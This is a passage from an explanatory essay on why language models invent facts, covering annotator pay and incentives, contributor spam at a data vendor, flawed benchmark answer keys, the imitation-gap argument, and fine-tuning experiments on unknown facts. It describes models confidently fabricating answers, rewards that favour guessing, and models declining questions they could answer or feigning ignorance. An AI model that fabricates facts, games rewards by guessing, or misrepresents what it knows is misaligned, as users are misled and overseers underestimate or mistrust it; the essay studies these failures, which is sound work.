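These percentages shouldn't be applied to annotators in general. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with complaints, and the sample included content moderators and search raters as well as people who work on chatbots. The individual accounts are stronger evidence, because workers at different vendors independently described similar timers and the documents Bloomberg obtained also contained very short deadlines.

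Careful work also seems to give annotators little protection from losing their jobs. Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. One worker with a PhD said that people were "randomly let go" whether they did a good job or a bad one. In September 2025, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a vendor that works on Gemini, after several had complained about pay discrepancies, AFP reported. The Nation (2025) had earlier covered demands by GlobalLogic's raters for better pay and job security, and the company declined to comment. If annotators expect to lose their jobs soon whatever they do, they have little reason to check facts to keep them.

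### When money buys accuracy

Experiments with crowd workers suggest that paying annotators more would make them more careful only under certain conditions. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed more tasks when the pay was higher, but didn't do them any better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

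Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a more encouraging result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 workers on the same platform a base of 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the bonus regardless, and the rest received no bonus. When workers didn't know how much they had to do to get paid, as is usual, either kind of bonus led them to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. Total pay per worker was about 97 cents with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the guaranteed one, because many people didn't earn the conditional bonus.

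It's odd that an unconditional dollar improved the work at all. Ho and colleagues think that the workers were afraid of rejection, which costs them the payment and damages their approval rating. To test this, they promised some workers the base payment for finding just one mistake. Without a bonus, those workers found about 1.5 fewer mistakes than people who had no such promise. Ho and colleagues then proposed a model in which a worker chooses the level of quality, q, that maximises

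U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort needed to reach quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment at that quality. A higher base payment improves the work only if the worker believes that poor work might be rejected and go unpaid.

Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no benefit from higher pay because their tasks were easy or their instructions made the required standard clear. The number of available tasks may also have mattered. In the proofreading experiment, each person could do the task only once, so rushing gained them free time but no extra payments. If an annotator with a single task values 15 minutes of free time at $4.50, checking in the $6 example is worthwhile once it raises the chance of payment by 75 percentage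 points. At $12, a rise of 37.5 points is enough. When tasks are unlimited, a higher rate also increases the earnings from rushing, so it no longer makes checking more worthwhile by comparison.

The bonus has to be big enough for workers to notice. Ho and colleagues found that five cents did little, and that each additional dollar led people to find about 1.4 more mistakes. Requiring workers to find every mistake the others had found didn't clearly improve results either, perhaps because some gave up. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, a 2013 study on the same platform, the size of the bonus alone made no difference to quality, but people did better work when it rose between two tasks and worse work when it fell. A vendor that cuts its rates mid-project may therefore get less careful work than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

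Even a generous bonus can fail to improve work if trying harder doesn't help. Ho and colleagues asked 400 people to transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Without a bonus, people got 75.4% of the words right, and none of the three bonus schemes significantly improved accuracy. People who spent longer on the recordings didn't do noticeably better, whereas in the proofreading task each extra minute was associated with finding 0.42 more mistakes.

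Anyone willing to spend a few minutes can find the date of the Tay Bridge collapse, just as they could find the spelling mistakes. Judging whether a proof is valid or a dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease may be more like the recordings, at least for a rater with no training in the subject. An accuracy bonus could get raters to check facts like the date, but for questions like the other two, the lab has to hire someone who can judge the answer.

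How accuracy is measured also matters. Ho and colleagues set their bonus threshold by what other workers had found, which is fine for spelling. But the same method would penalise an annotator who looked up the answer to a question that most people get wrong.

### Experts in name only

Hiring specialists helps only if the vendor verifies their expertise. In 2025 the magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI that was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. According to Landymore in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents described a flood of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning that contributors had generated with GPT.

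Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway, because there weren't enough people to catch them. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody checked whether contributors had them. Some people Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a computer's location.

In terms of the $6 example, little of the bad work was refused, and some people lost almost nothing when they were dismissed. Copying an answer from a chatbot takes even less time than a glance, so hourly earnings could be far above $72. Projects for experts also tend to pay more, which makes them more attractive to people who only claim to be experts.

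Scale AI said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before data went to customers. The claim about safeguards could be true even if the contractors' accounts are accurate, because a vendor can pay for a bad answer and then discard it. The reporting shows that contributors submitted a lot of spam, but not how much of it, if any, Google used for training.

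Real expertise can also go unused or unrewarded. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answer. The worker said managers sometimes discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. A biologist with a PhD said the vendor had recruited experts but, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. When pay depends on acceptance, experts can lose money for a correct answer that looks wrong to a reviewer who knows less, so they may learn to avoid saying anything that would surprise the reviewer.

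### Prizes for questions that models get wrong

Labs also pay people to find a model's weaknesses. One former Outlier worker described a project where contributors had two hours to get a model to "break" and earned nothing if they failed. Paying this way gives people a strong reason to look hard for mistakes, but also to report mistakes that aren't there.

The best evidence on how this can go wrong comes from an exam for AI models rather than from training data. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered a $500,000 prize pool for difficult questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The exam has 2,500 questions. The organisers considered a question only if leading models failed to give the answer its writer had supplied, which could happen because the models were wrong or because the supplied answer was wrong.

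The filter can therefore concentrate errors even if everyone is honest. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, only 95 of those pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also pass, because a model that knows the subject will give a different answer from the official one. About a third of the resulting exam (50 out of 145) is then faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions. As models improve, fewer sound questions pass and the share of faulty ones grows.

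Reviewers could have caught these errors, but they didn't have to verify an author's full reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. Most serious checks of a research-level chemistry question take longer than that.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used its own research agent and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected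 that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published accounts of the gases that make up the Earth.

The exam's organisers responded with their own review, which covered health questions as well as biology and chemistry. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The organisers argued that this much disagreement is normal for difficult material, and they have a point, since experts often disagree, especially about medicine. But even 18% is a lot for an answer key, and disagreement among experts doesn't explain the oganesson question.

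Neither review can separate the effect of the prize from that of the filter or the five-minute limit. To do that, someone would have to audit equally difficult questions whose writers didn't need to defeat a model. A lab that pays annotators for stumping its chatbot faces the same problem and could reduce it by paying only after a second expert has reached the official answer without seeing it. This check would take far longer than five minutes per question, and the lab would have to pay for that time.

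## Why might imitating a better-informed annotator make a model invent facts?

A model that imitates annotators' demonstrations may learn to invent facts even if the lab pays for careful checking and every demonstration is correct. The annotators could look things up before they answered, but the model has no access to what they found, so it may copy their confident manner without having the knowledge behind it.

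### A birth year

An annotator is asked when a minor Victorian engineer was born. She finds him in a biographical dictionary and writes, "He was born in 1843." The training file contains the question and her answer, but not the dictionary entry. Suppose the model's pretraining text mentioned the engineer only in passing, so the model can narrow his birth year to the 1840s but assigns equal probability to all ten years.

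Annotators answer thousands of questions this way, and fine-tuning trains the model to predict what they write. Call the annotator's sentence x and the information she found h. The best prediction anyone could make without seeing h is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

The sum runs over every possible finding h that the annotator might have made. P(h) is the probability of h given the information available to the model, and P(x | h) is the probability that an annotator who found h would write x.

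Here h is the year in the dictionary, and each of the ten years has a probability of 1/10. Only an annotator who reads 1843 writes "He was born in 1843", so that sentence gets a total probability of 1/10, as do the sentences for the other nine years. For "I don't know", every term in the sum is zero, because nobody writes that after reading the entry. The model's uncertainty spreads the probability over ten equally confident sentences, so the user can't tell from the answer that the model is uncertain.

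When the model generates an answer from these probabilities, it in effect picks a year at random and writes what an annotator would write after seeing that year in print. The answer therefore always sounds certain, though it is right only one time in ten.

Training would even penalise the model for answering "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning reduces −log P(x), where x is the sentence the annotator wrote. A model that gives each of ten possible years a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.3 on this example. If it put half of its probability on "I don't know" and divided the rest equally among the years, the annotator's sentence would get 1/20 and the loss would rise to 3.0.

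The hidden information can come from a calculator as well as a reference book. An annotator who uses one to do a sum and writes down only the result creates the same problem for a model that can't do the sum.

### Doors, boxes and slot machines

Researchers who train simulated robots had already described this effect. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a student imitating a better-informed teacher learns the average of the teacher's actions across all the situations the student can't tell apart.

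In one of their examples, an agent faces several doors, say four. One has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked, but one hides a reward of 2 and the other two a penalty of 2. The good door changes from round to round. The teacher always knows which door is good and opens it. A student that can't see this learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, and loses two thirds of a point per round on average. It would do better to learn the code and collect 1 every time, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs to. Similarly, an annotator with a dictionary never needs to write "I don't know", so the model gets no examples of that answer to imitate.

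Weihs and colleagues call the difference between teacher and student the "imitation gap". It is still a problem in robotics, but according to *RAIL* (2026) it disappears if the teacher's action doesn't depend on anything the student can't see. An annotator meets this condition when summarising a newspaper report using only the report, but not when answering from a dictionary that the model can't see.

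*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can become overconfident after it guesses. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only pick at random. But in every record, the opened box contained the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half.

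The same thing can happen in the middle of an answer. Once the model has written that the engineer was born in 1843, it may add that he was 36 when the Tay Bridge fell. In the demonstrations, someone had looked up each stated year, so the model has learned to base further claims on the years it states.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which paid out far more often than the others. The model learned from an expert who usually chose the best arm. When the model treated its own earlier choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three published runs and mostly stayed there. When it treated only the payouts as evidence, it ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three runs. Payouts can correct a bad guess on a slot machine, but a chatbot that has just made up a birth year usually gets no such correction before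 it finishes the answer.

Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when the model can infer most of the hidden information from what it observes. The effect should therefore be smaller for a famous engineer than for an obscure one.

### Schulman's talk and Goldberg's essay

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that uses this graph to produce answers. If a demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as "sci-fi" and that fact is in the graph, the model learns to output facts it has. But if a demonstration names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo and that fact isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer without having the fact. Both demonstrations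 are correct, and the annotator who wrote them usually can't tell which of the two facts the model has.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg found this argument persuasive and wrote it up in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge, leaving out creative writing and tasks with a supplied text. If the model doesn't know a demonstrated answer, he sees two possible results. It may memorise that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, since a lab wants the model to handle questions that aren't in the training data. Or it may generalise, in which case it learns to make up answers.

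Goldberg argues that a model can learn to invent facts even when all the answers it is trained on are true. The annotator has found the year she states, but the model learns to state a year because someone has asked for one.

Goldberg overstates the case by writing that the argument "provably holds". The averaging formula is mathematics, but only experiments can show whether a real model memorises or generalises.

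### What changes with a reward

Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that labs need reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct birth year scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. A model that guesses among ten equally likely years earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

Abstaining scores 0, so training on this reward should lead the model to abstain. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 50%. A lab that wants a more cautious model can increase the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer scores −3, the expected reward for answering is positive only when p is above 75%.

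The result depends heavily on that penalty. If wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, the guess scores 0.1 on average, which is better than "I don't know". *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that training and evaluation can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A chatbot could learn to make up answers this way even if its annotators had no information that it lacked.

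A reward of this kind also sets only how confident the model should be before it answers, not how sure it should sound. If the year is right, an unhedged "He was born in 1843" earns the same reward whether the model's confidence is 51% or 99%.

For this to work, the model must have some internal signal of whether it knows the answer, and there is good reason to think it does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its statements are accurate, and Schulman said that models seem able to judge this at least for simple questions. The model must also sometimes say "I don't know", or the reward has nothing to reinforce. Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations that admit ignorance. The model can learn the phrase by imitating them, then learn from the reward when to use it.

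### When the model knows more than the annotator

The formula also applies when the model is better informed than the annotator. Suppose 30% of annotators can't remember when the Tay Bridge fell, have no time to look it up, and write that they don't know. The model has seen the date many times in pretraining, but knowing it doesn't help the model predict whether a particular annotator remembered. The best imitation is therefore to say "I don't know" 30% of the time. This would also be dishonest, because the model would be misrepresenting what it knows.

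The model may also learn which subjects annotators often don't know. If most of them give up on organic chemistry, it can learn to decline chemistry questions that it could answer easily. Goldberg similarly argues that models that learn from another chatbot's answers may decline questions they could have answered because the other chatbot couldn't.

Declining a question the model could answer usually does less harm than inventing a birth year, since the user at least knows to look elsewhere. But it can lead a lab to underestimate its model. One model can easily have both problems, inventing facts about obscure engineers while declining questions on chemistry. Which problem is more common depends partly on the project's rules. A rule like Databricks', which let employees pick questions they could answer, would favour inventing facts.

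Web search doesn't remove the mismatch between what the model knows and what the annotator knows if the model also learns from annotators when to search. An annotator who already knows a date has no reason to look it up, so a model that imitates her will skip searches it needs. If she knows less than the model, it will learn to run searches it doesn't need.

### Does the model learn the habit or the fact?

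The main objection is that fine-tuning may add the missing facts to the model. One commenter on Goldberg's essay argued that Schulman's picture fits a model in which training adjusts only the last few layers and leaves the graph of facts unchanged. The commenter wrote that labs commonly adjust all the weights, which changes the graph too, so training on the *Solo* example also adds facts about *Solo*.

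Models can memorise demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues went through theirs 16 times when they built InstructGPT, and after the first pass the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, a typical sign of memorising. But for the largest model, learning from demonstrations took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, a little over 0.1% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and therefore had a limited ability to teach new capabilities.

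More importantly, the objection applies only to questions in the training data. A model that has stored 1843 can honestly answer a question about that engineer, but it learns nothing about the birth years of the thousands of other engineers users might ask about, and for those it has only the habit. A single demonstration can also partly teach both the fact and the habit.

The commenter also compared full fine-tuning to pretraining, which nobody accuses of teaching models to lie. I think pretraining does teach models to invent facts, though I wouldn't call that lying. People who write web pages also know things that the model can't see, and Ortega and colleagues applied their argument to pretrained models. But pretraining text includes some people saying they don't know, while demonstrations from annotators who look everything up contain hardly any such admissions. So fine-tuning probably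 strengthens an existing habit rather than creating it.

### InstructGPT's awkward numbers

Another commenter raised what looks like direct counter-evidence. If imitation teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning cures it, the version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations should hallucinate more than the finished one. On the tasks OpenAI measured, it hallucinated less. These are the figures that OpenAI published, with all model sizes combined:

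| Model | Hallucinations, text supplied (lower is better) | TruthfulQA score, no text supplied (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Demonstrations only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT, with RLHF | 17.2% | 41.3% |

(The InstructGPT paper gives 21% instead of 17.2% for the finished model, but the model trained only on demonstrations does better on either figure.)

A third commenter replied that the advantage held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. That's hard to reconcile with the overall difference of 9.4 percentage points in the table. If the two smaller sizes showed no advantage and each size counted equally, the largest would need a lead of about 28 points.

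A better reply is that the hallucination figures concern tasks with a supplied text, where annotators have little or no information that the model lacks. *RAIL* implies that a model should be able to imitate annotators safely on these tasks, and the 7.8% rate is roughly consistent with that. The higher rate after RLHF needs another explanation, which may be that Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when labelling the training data.

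The models rank differently on TruthfulQA, where they are given no text to rely on. The model trained only on demonstrations did slightly worse than GPT-3, while InstructGPT did much better than both. This fits Schulman's account but supports it only weakly, because a model may fail a TruthfulQA question when its training data repeated a common myth too often, not because it lacks the fact. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, since Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring overstated the gains from RLHF and describe the gains in human evaluations as small but significant.

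One of their results suggests that a model trained by imitation can still abstain when told to, though it does so much less by default. By automatic scoring, the largest model trained only on demonstrations gave false answers to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions. When the prompt also told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, this fell to 15%, while the share of answers that were both true and informative dropped only from 27% to 21%.

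### What an experiment has to show

Neither column of the table tests the argument directly, because nobody checked which facts the models had before fine-tuning. The argument's distinctive prediction is that demonstrations containing facts a model lacks will make it give more confident answers to *other* questions that it can't answer correctly.

For a fair test, researchers would train one copy of a pretrained model on answers it had already learned and another on equally correct answers it hadn't, with the same wording and number of examples. They would then ask both for the birth years of people who appear in neither set and about whom the original model had learned nothing. If the argument is right, the second copy should name a year more often and abstain less. If fine-tuning only stores facts, the two should behave alike. An explanation based on rewards for guessing wouldn't predict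 a difference either, since neither copy receives a reward. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that report experiments along these lines.

Researchers running such a test have to record how often the model declines to answer and how confident its answers sound, as well as how many are wrong. A model could make more mistakes after fine-tuning because it has lost facts it learned earlier, which is a different failure from confidently guessing at facts it never learned.

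The first copy may also need some demonstrations of admitting ignorance. If every example shows a confident answer to a question the model can answer, the examples fit the rules "say what you know" and "always give an answer" equally well. A model that learned the second rule would invent facts about the engineer even though none of its demonstrations went beyond its knowledge.

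## What happens in experiments when models are trained on facts they lack?

Several groups of researchers have found that training a model on facts it lacks makes it worse at answering questions it could answer before. There is less evidence on whether this training also makes the model guess more about things it never knew, as the hidden-information argument predicts.

### Four grades of knowledge

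Experiments that train a model on facts it lacks must first determine which facts it already has. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called SliCK, which later researchers have adopted.

They studied PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had been through pretraining but no fine-tuning. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions about entries in the public database Wikidata. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the likeliest next token, plus 16 answers that it generated with some randomness. These 170 answers put the question into one of four grades:

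| Grade | Likeliest answer | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

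Toledo District is in Belize, and the model named its capital correctly as Punta Gorda with some prompts but said Belmopan with others.

The Unknown grade seems to identify facts the model lacks. No copy of the model fine-tuned on other facts, whether from a single grade or from the natural mixture of grades, answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### Damage that comes late

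Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on 6,142 questions with correct answers, and varied the share of Unknown questions between copies. They stopped training some copies when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. They trained other copies for 50 passes, by which time those copies had memorised every answer.

The copies learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, they had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones, and the Unknown ones had done almost no harm. A copy that trained without them scored about the same. The damage came later, as the copies learned the new facts. These are the results for copies that trained on a single grade:

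| Trained only on | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

(A third of the test questions were Unknown, which is one reason the overall scores are low.)

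After 50 passes on Unknown facts alone, the model got almost half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, though it had answered them correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, a narrower definition than usual because it covers only questions that the model could answer after pretraining.

Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted test accuracy, in percent, quite well:

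accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half of the training set is Unknown, a copy that has learned only the known half has K = 0.5 and U = 0, and the formula predicts a score of 40.6%. If the copy then learns the Unknown half, the predicted score drops by about 4.2 points. The copy actually trained on such a mixture went from 43.0% to 38.8%, so the formula gets the drop right but puts both scores slightly too low.

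Copies that have learned more Unknown facts have also trained for longer, so the formula alone can't show which does the damage. But copies trained for 50 passes on only the known part of a mixture lost very little. Long training did serious harm only when the data contained facts the model barely knew or didn't know.

A lab can therefore protect its model by stopping fine-tuning early or by filtering out Unknown examples. Early stopping is harder when a lab fine-tunes on many tasks at once, since performance on each may peak at a different time. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta used an approach closer to filtering for its Llama 3 models, keeping the fine-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

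A filter can also be too strict. The copy trained on MaybeKnown facts scored higher than the one trained on HighlyKnown facts, mainly because it answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the other copy. Training on half-known facts seems to help a model recall other half-known facts. A lab that used only demonstrations with facts as familiar as the capital of France would lose this benefit.

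### Similar names

Teaching a model a new fact, such as where Benedict is, can make it forget one it already knew, such as who founded Science of Mind. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared three explanations for this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The model might copy the habit of always giving an answer, even when it doesn't know one. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with stored facts about things with similar names.

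The researchers first reproduced the damage in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy reached 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. A copy trained only on the known facts stayed at about 96%. Accuracy fell further on less secure knowledge, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

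To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places got names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others got random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question wording, countries and training method were the same for both groups, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

Training on a million spliced names reduced accuracy on real, previously known places by 39 points. Training on random identifiers reduced it by only 0 to 4 points, whether there were a thousand or a million.

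This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, because a million new facts should take up a similar amount of room whatever the places are called. It also counts against a general answering habit as the cause of the forgetting, because with identifiers, the model got just as much practice answering questions it had no basis for answering, yet forgot very little.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested names in between, replacing one or two tokens of each spliced name with random ones. With 10,000 new facts, the losses were:

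| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spliced | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| Spliced, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Spliced, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Similarity here means how closely the model's internal representations of the names match, where 1 is identical. In a separate test with a million facts, replacing the countries with made-up ones hardly affected the losses, so the losses depended on the place names rather than the answers.

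Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple theory of memory. A model represents each name as a list of numbers, and its weights turn that list into a score for every possible answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the weights. Because the list for Milan resembles the one for Bergadena, Greece also gets a higher score as an answer for Milan:

change in Greece's score for Milan ≈ learning rate × push towards Greece × overlap between the two names

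One such change is too small to matter, but thousands of them add up. The theory predicts that the risk of forgetting Milan's country rises with S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan. The model forgets when a wrong country scores higher than Italy, which happens more easily if Italy's score was only slightly higher before. This may be why MaybeKnown facts are forgotten more.

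The theory ranks the four kinds of name correctly but doesn't predict the amount of damage each does if we use the similarities in the table. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers would give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand spliced names can't give an S above 10,000, yet they did over twice as much damage as the identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative. The raw similarities probably include features that all names share but that play no part in recalling a country.

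### Invented people

With real facts, researchers can only estimate what a model learned in pretraining. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. Before fine-tuning, they trained a small Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of them. They used questions about half of those 2,000 as known training data and kept the other half for testing. The other 1,000 invented people were unknown to the model.

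Dang and colleagues trained a model on four types of fact. When all four were about known people, the model got 54.9% of the birth years in the test right. When only the birth-year training questions were replaced with questions about unknown people, this fell to 25.2%, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. The other types of fact also showed heavy losses when they were the unknown type and small losses otherwise. Larger size did not prevent the heavy losses, as models with 8 and 32 billion parameters lost roughly three quarters or more of their accuracy on the affected type.

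Training a model on a few facts it didn't know could do a lot of harm if the training data contained no other facts of the same type. The harm was much smaller when Dang and colleagues kept known examples of that type in the data.

They trace the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. After training on unknown people, the model attended less to the person's name as it began its answer. One plausible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that names don't help the model predict birth years if its earlier training data contained nothing about any of the people. It can then do almost as well by attending only to the words "when" and "born" and producing a likely year. If the questions included some known people, ignoring names would make it miss answers it could have got right.

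Dang and colleagues tested whether attention matters by penalising changes in the attention layers' output during training. This greatly reduced the loss on the affected type of fact. But on other types, attention to names fell further than it did without the penalty, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

They also found that the damage affected questions with similar wording more than questions with the same meaning. For example, one set of tasks asked which of two people died first. A similarly worded question with the opposite meaning was "Who died later", and a rephrased version of the original was "identify which individual died at an earlier date". Across all the tasks, performance dropped by 16.6% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning and by 6.7% on rephrased questions.

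Shared wording can't be enough, though, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, and only names like Bergadena did much harm. The people in the biographies all had an English first name and a Chinese surname, so their names were always similar. Similar wording and similar names probably both matter. If so, demonstrations about obscure Victorian engineers would mostly endanger what a model knows about other Victorian engineers, particularly when users ask about them in the same words.

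The two groups' results also suggest that early stopping may protect well-known facts better than ones the model barely remembers. In the biography experiments, the model lost about half its accuracy on the affected type after a single pass, whereas PaLM 2-S showed little damage after five to ten. The model probably forgot the invented people more easily because it had learned about them from a small set of biographies and got only about half the answers right to begin with.

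### Protecting what the model knows

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to try to teach a model new facts without making it forget old ones. They trained the model on known facts for one pass to teach it the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on known and Unknown facts together, and penalised it whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from those of the frozen copy.

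With this penalty, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. The model still learned 93% of the Unknown facts, compared with 95% in ordinary fine-tuning. The usual alternative, penalizing changes to the model's weights, worked much less well.

The penalty needed to cover only the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probability at each position. Applying it to 76 random tokens worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the interference theory, because the most probable tokens include plausible rival answers, such as Italy and Greece for Milan.

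If a lab doesn't want its model to learn new facts, it can freeze most of the network. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which then learned the question format but only 1% of the Unknown facts. It still answered 93% of the held-out HighlyKnown questions correctly. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, updating only the attention layers didn't prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single component of those layers.

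The most realistic test used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers that a language model wrote. Compared with the highest factual accuracy that any run reached, ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points lower, self-distillation 1.7 points lower and attention-only training 0.9 points lower. A judge model rated the self-distilled model's answers about as highly as those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and the attention-only model's answers slightly lower.

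The Alpaca result is weak evidence of forgetting. The test had only 229 factual questions, and the ordinary model had set the best score partway through training. By the end, its accuracy was 2.6 points lower than before fine-tuning, a difference of about six questions. The mixed data may have contained too few new facts to lower accuracy much.

A simpler remedy, from Dang and colleagues, is to put some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data together worked less well.

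All of these methods protect old knowledge, but they may not stop a model from inventing facts. In attention-only training, for example, the model trained on 8,000 correct answers to questions it couldn't answer, and learned almost none of the facts in them. According to the hidden-information argument, this is how a model would learn to make up answers. A model whose training is stopped early is in a similar position, because it has practised answering the Unknown questions several times without learning most of the answers.

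### Questions the model could never answer

Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer beforehand, so the 15-point loss they found excludes any answers the model invented about facts it had never learned. Gekhman and colleagues included Unknown questions in their test, but accuracy can't show whether a model is guessing more. A model that used to say "I don't know" and now names a wrong year scores zero both times. None of the forgetting experiments measured how confident the wrong answers sounded.

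The results with random identifiers therefore rule out only part of the habit explanation. They show that practice in answering unanswerable questions isn't enough to make a model forget, but not whether it made the model more willing to guess about real places it had never read about. The model could have learned to guess only when a question contains an identifier, since Loc_fcfb46ee looks nothing like the name of a town.

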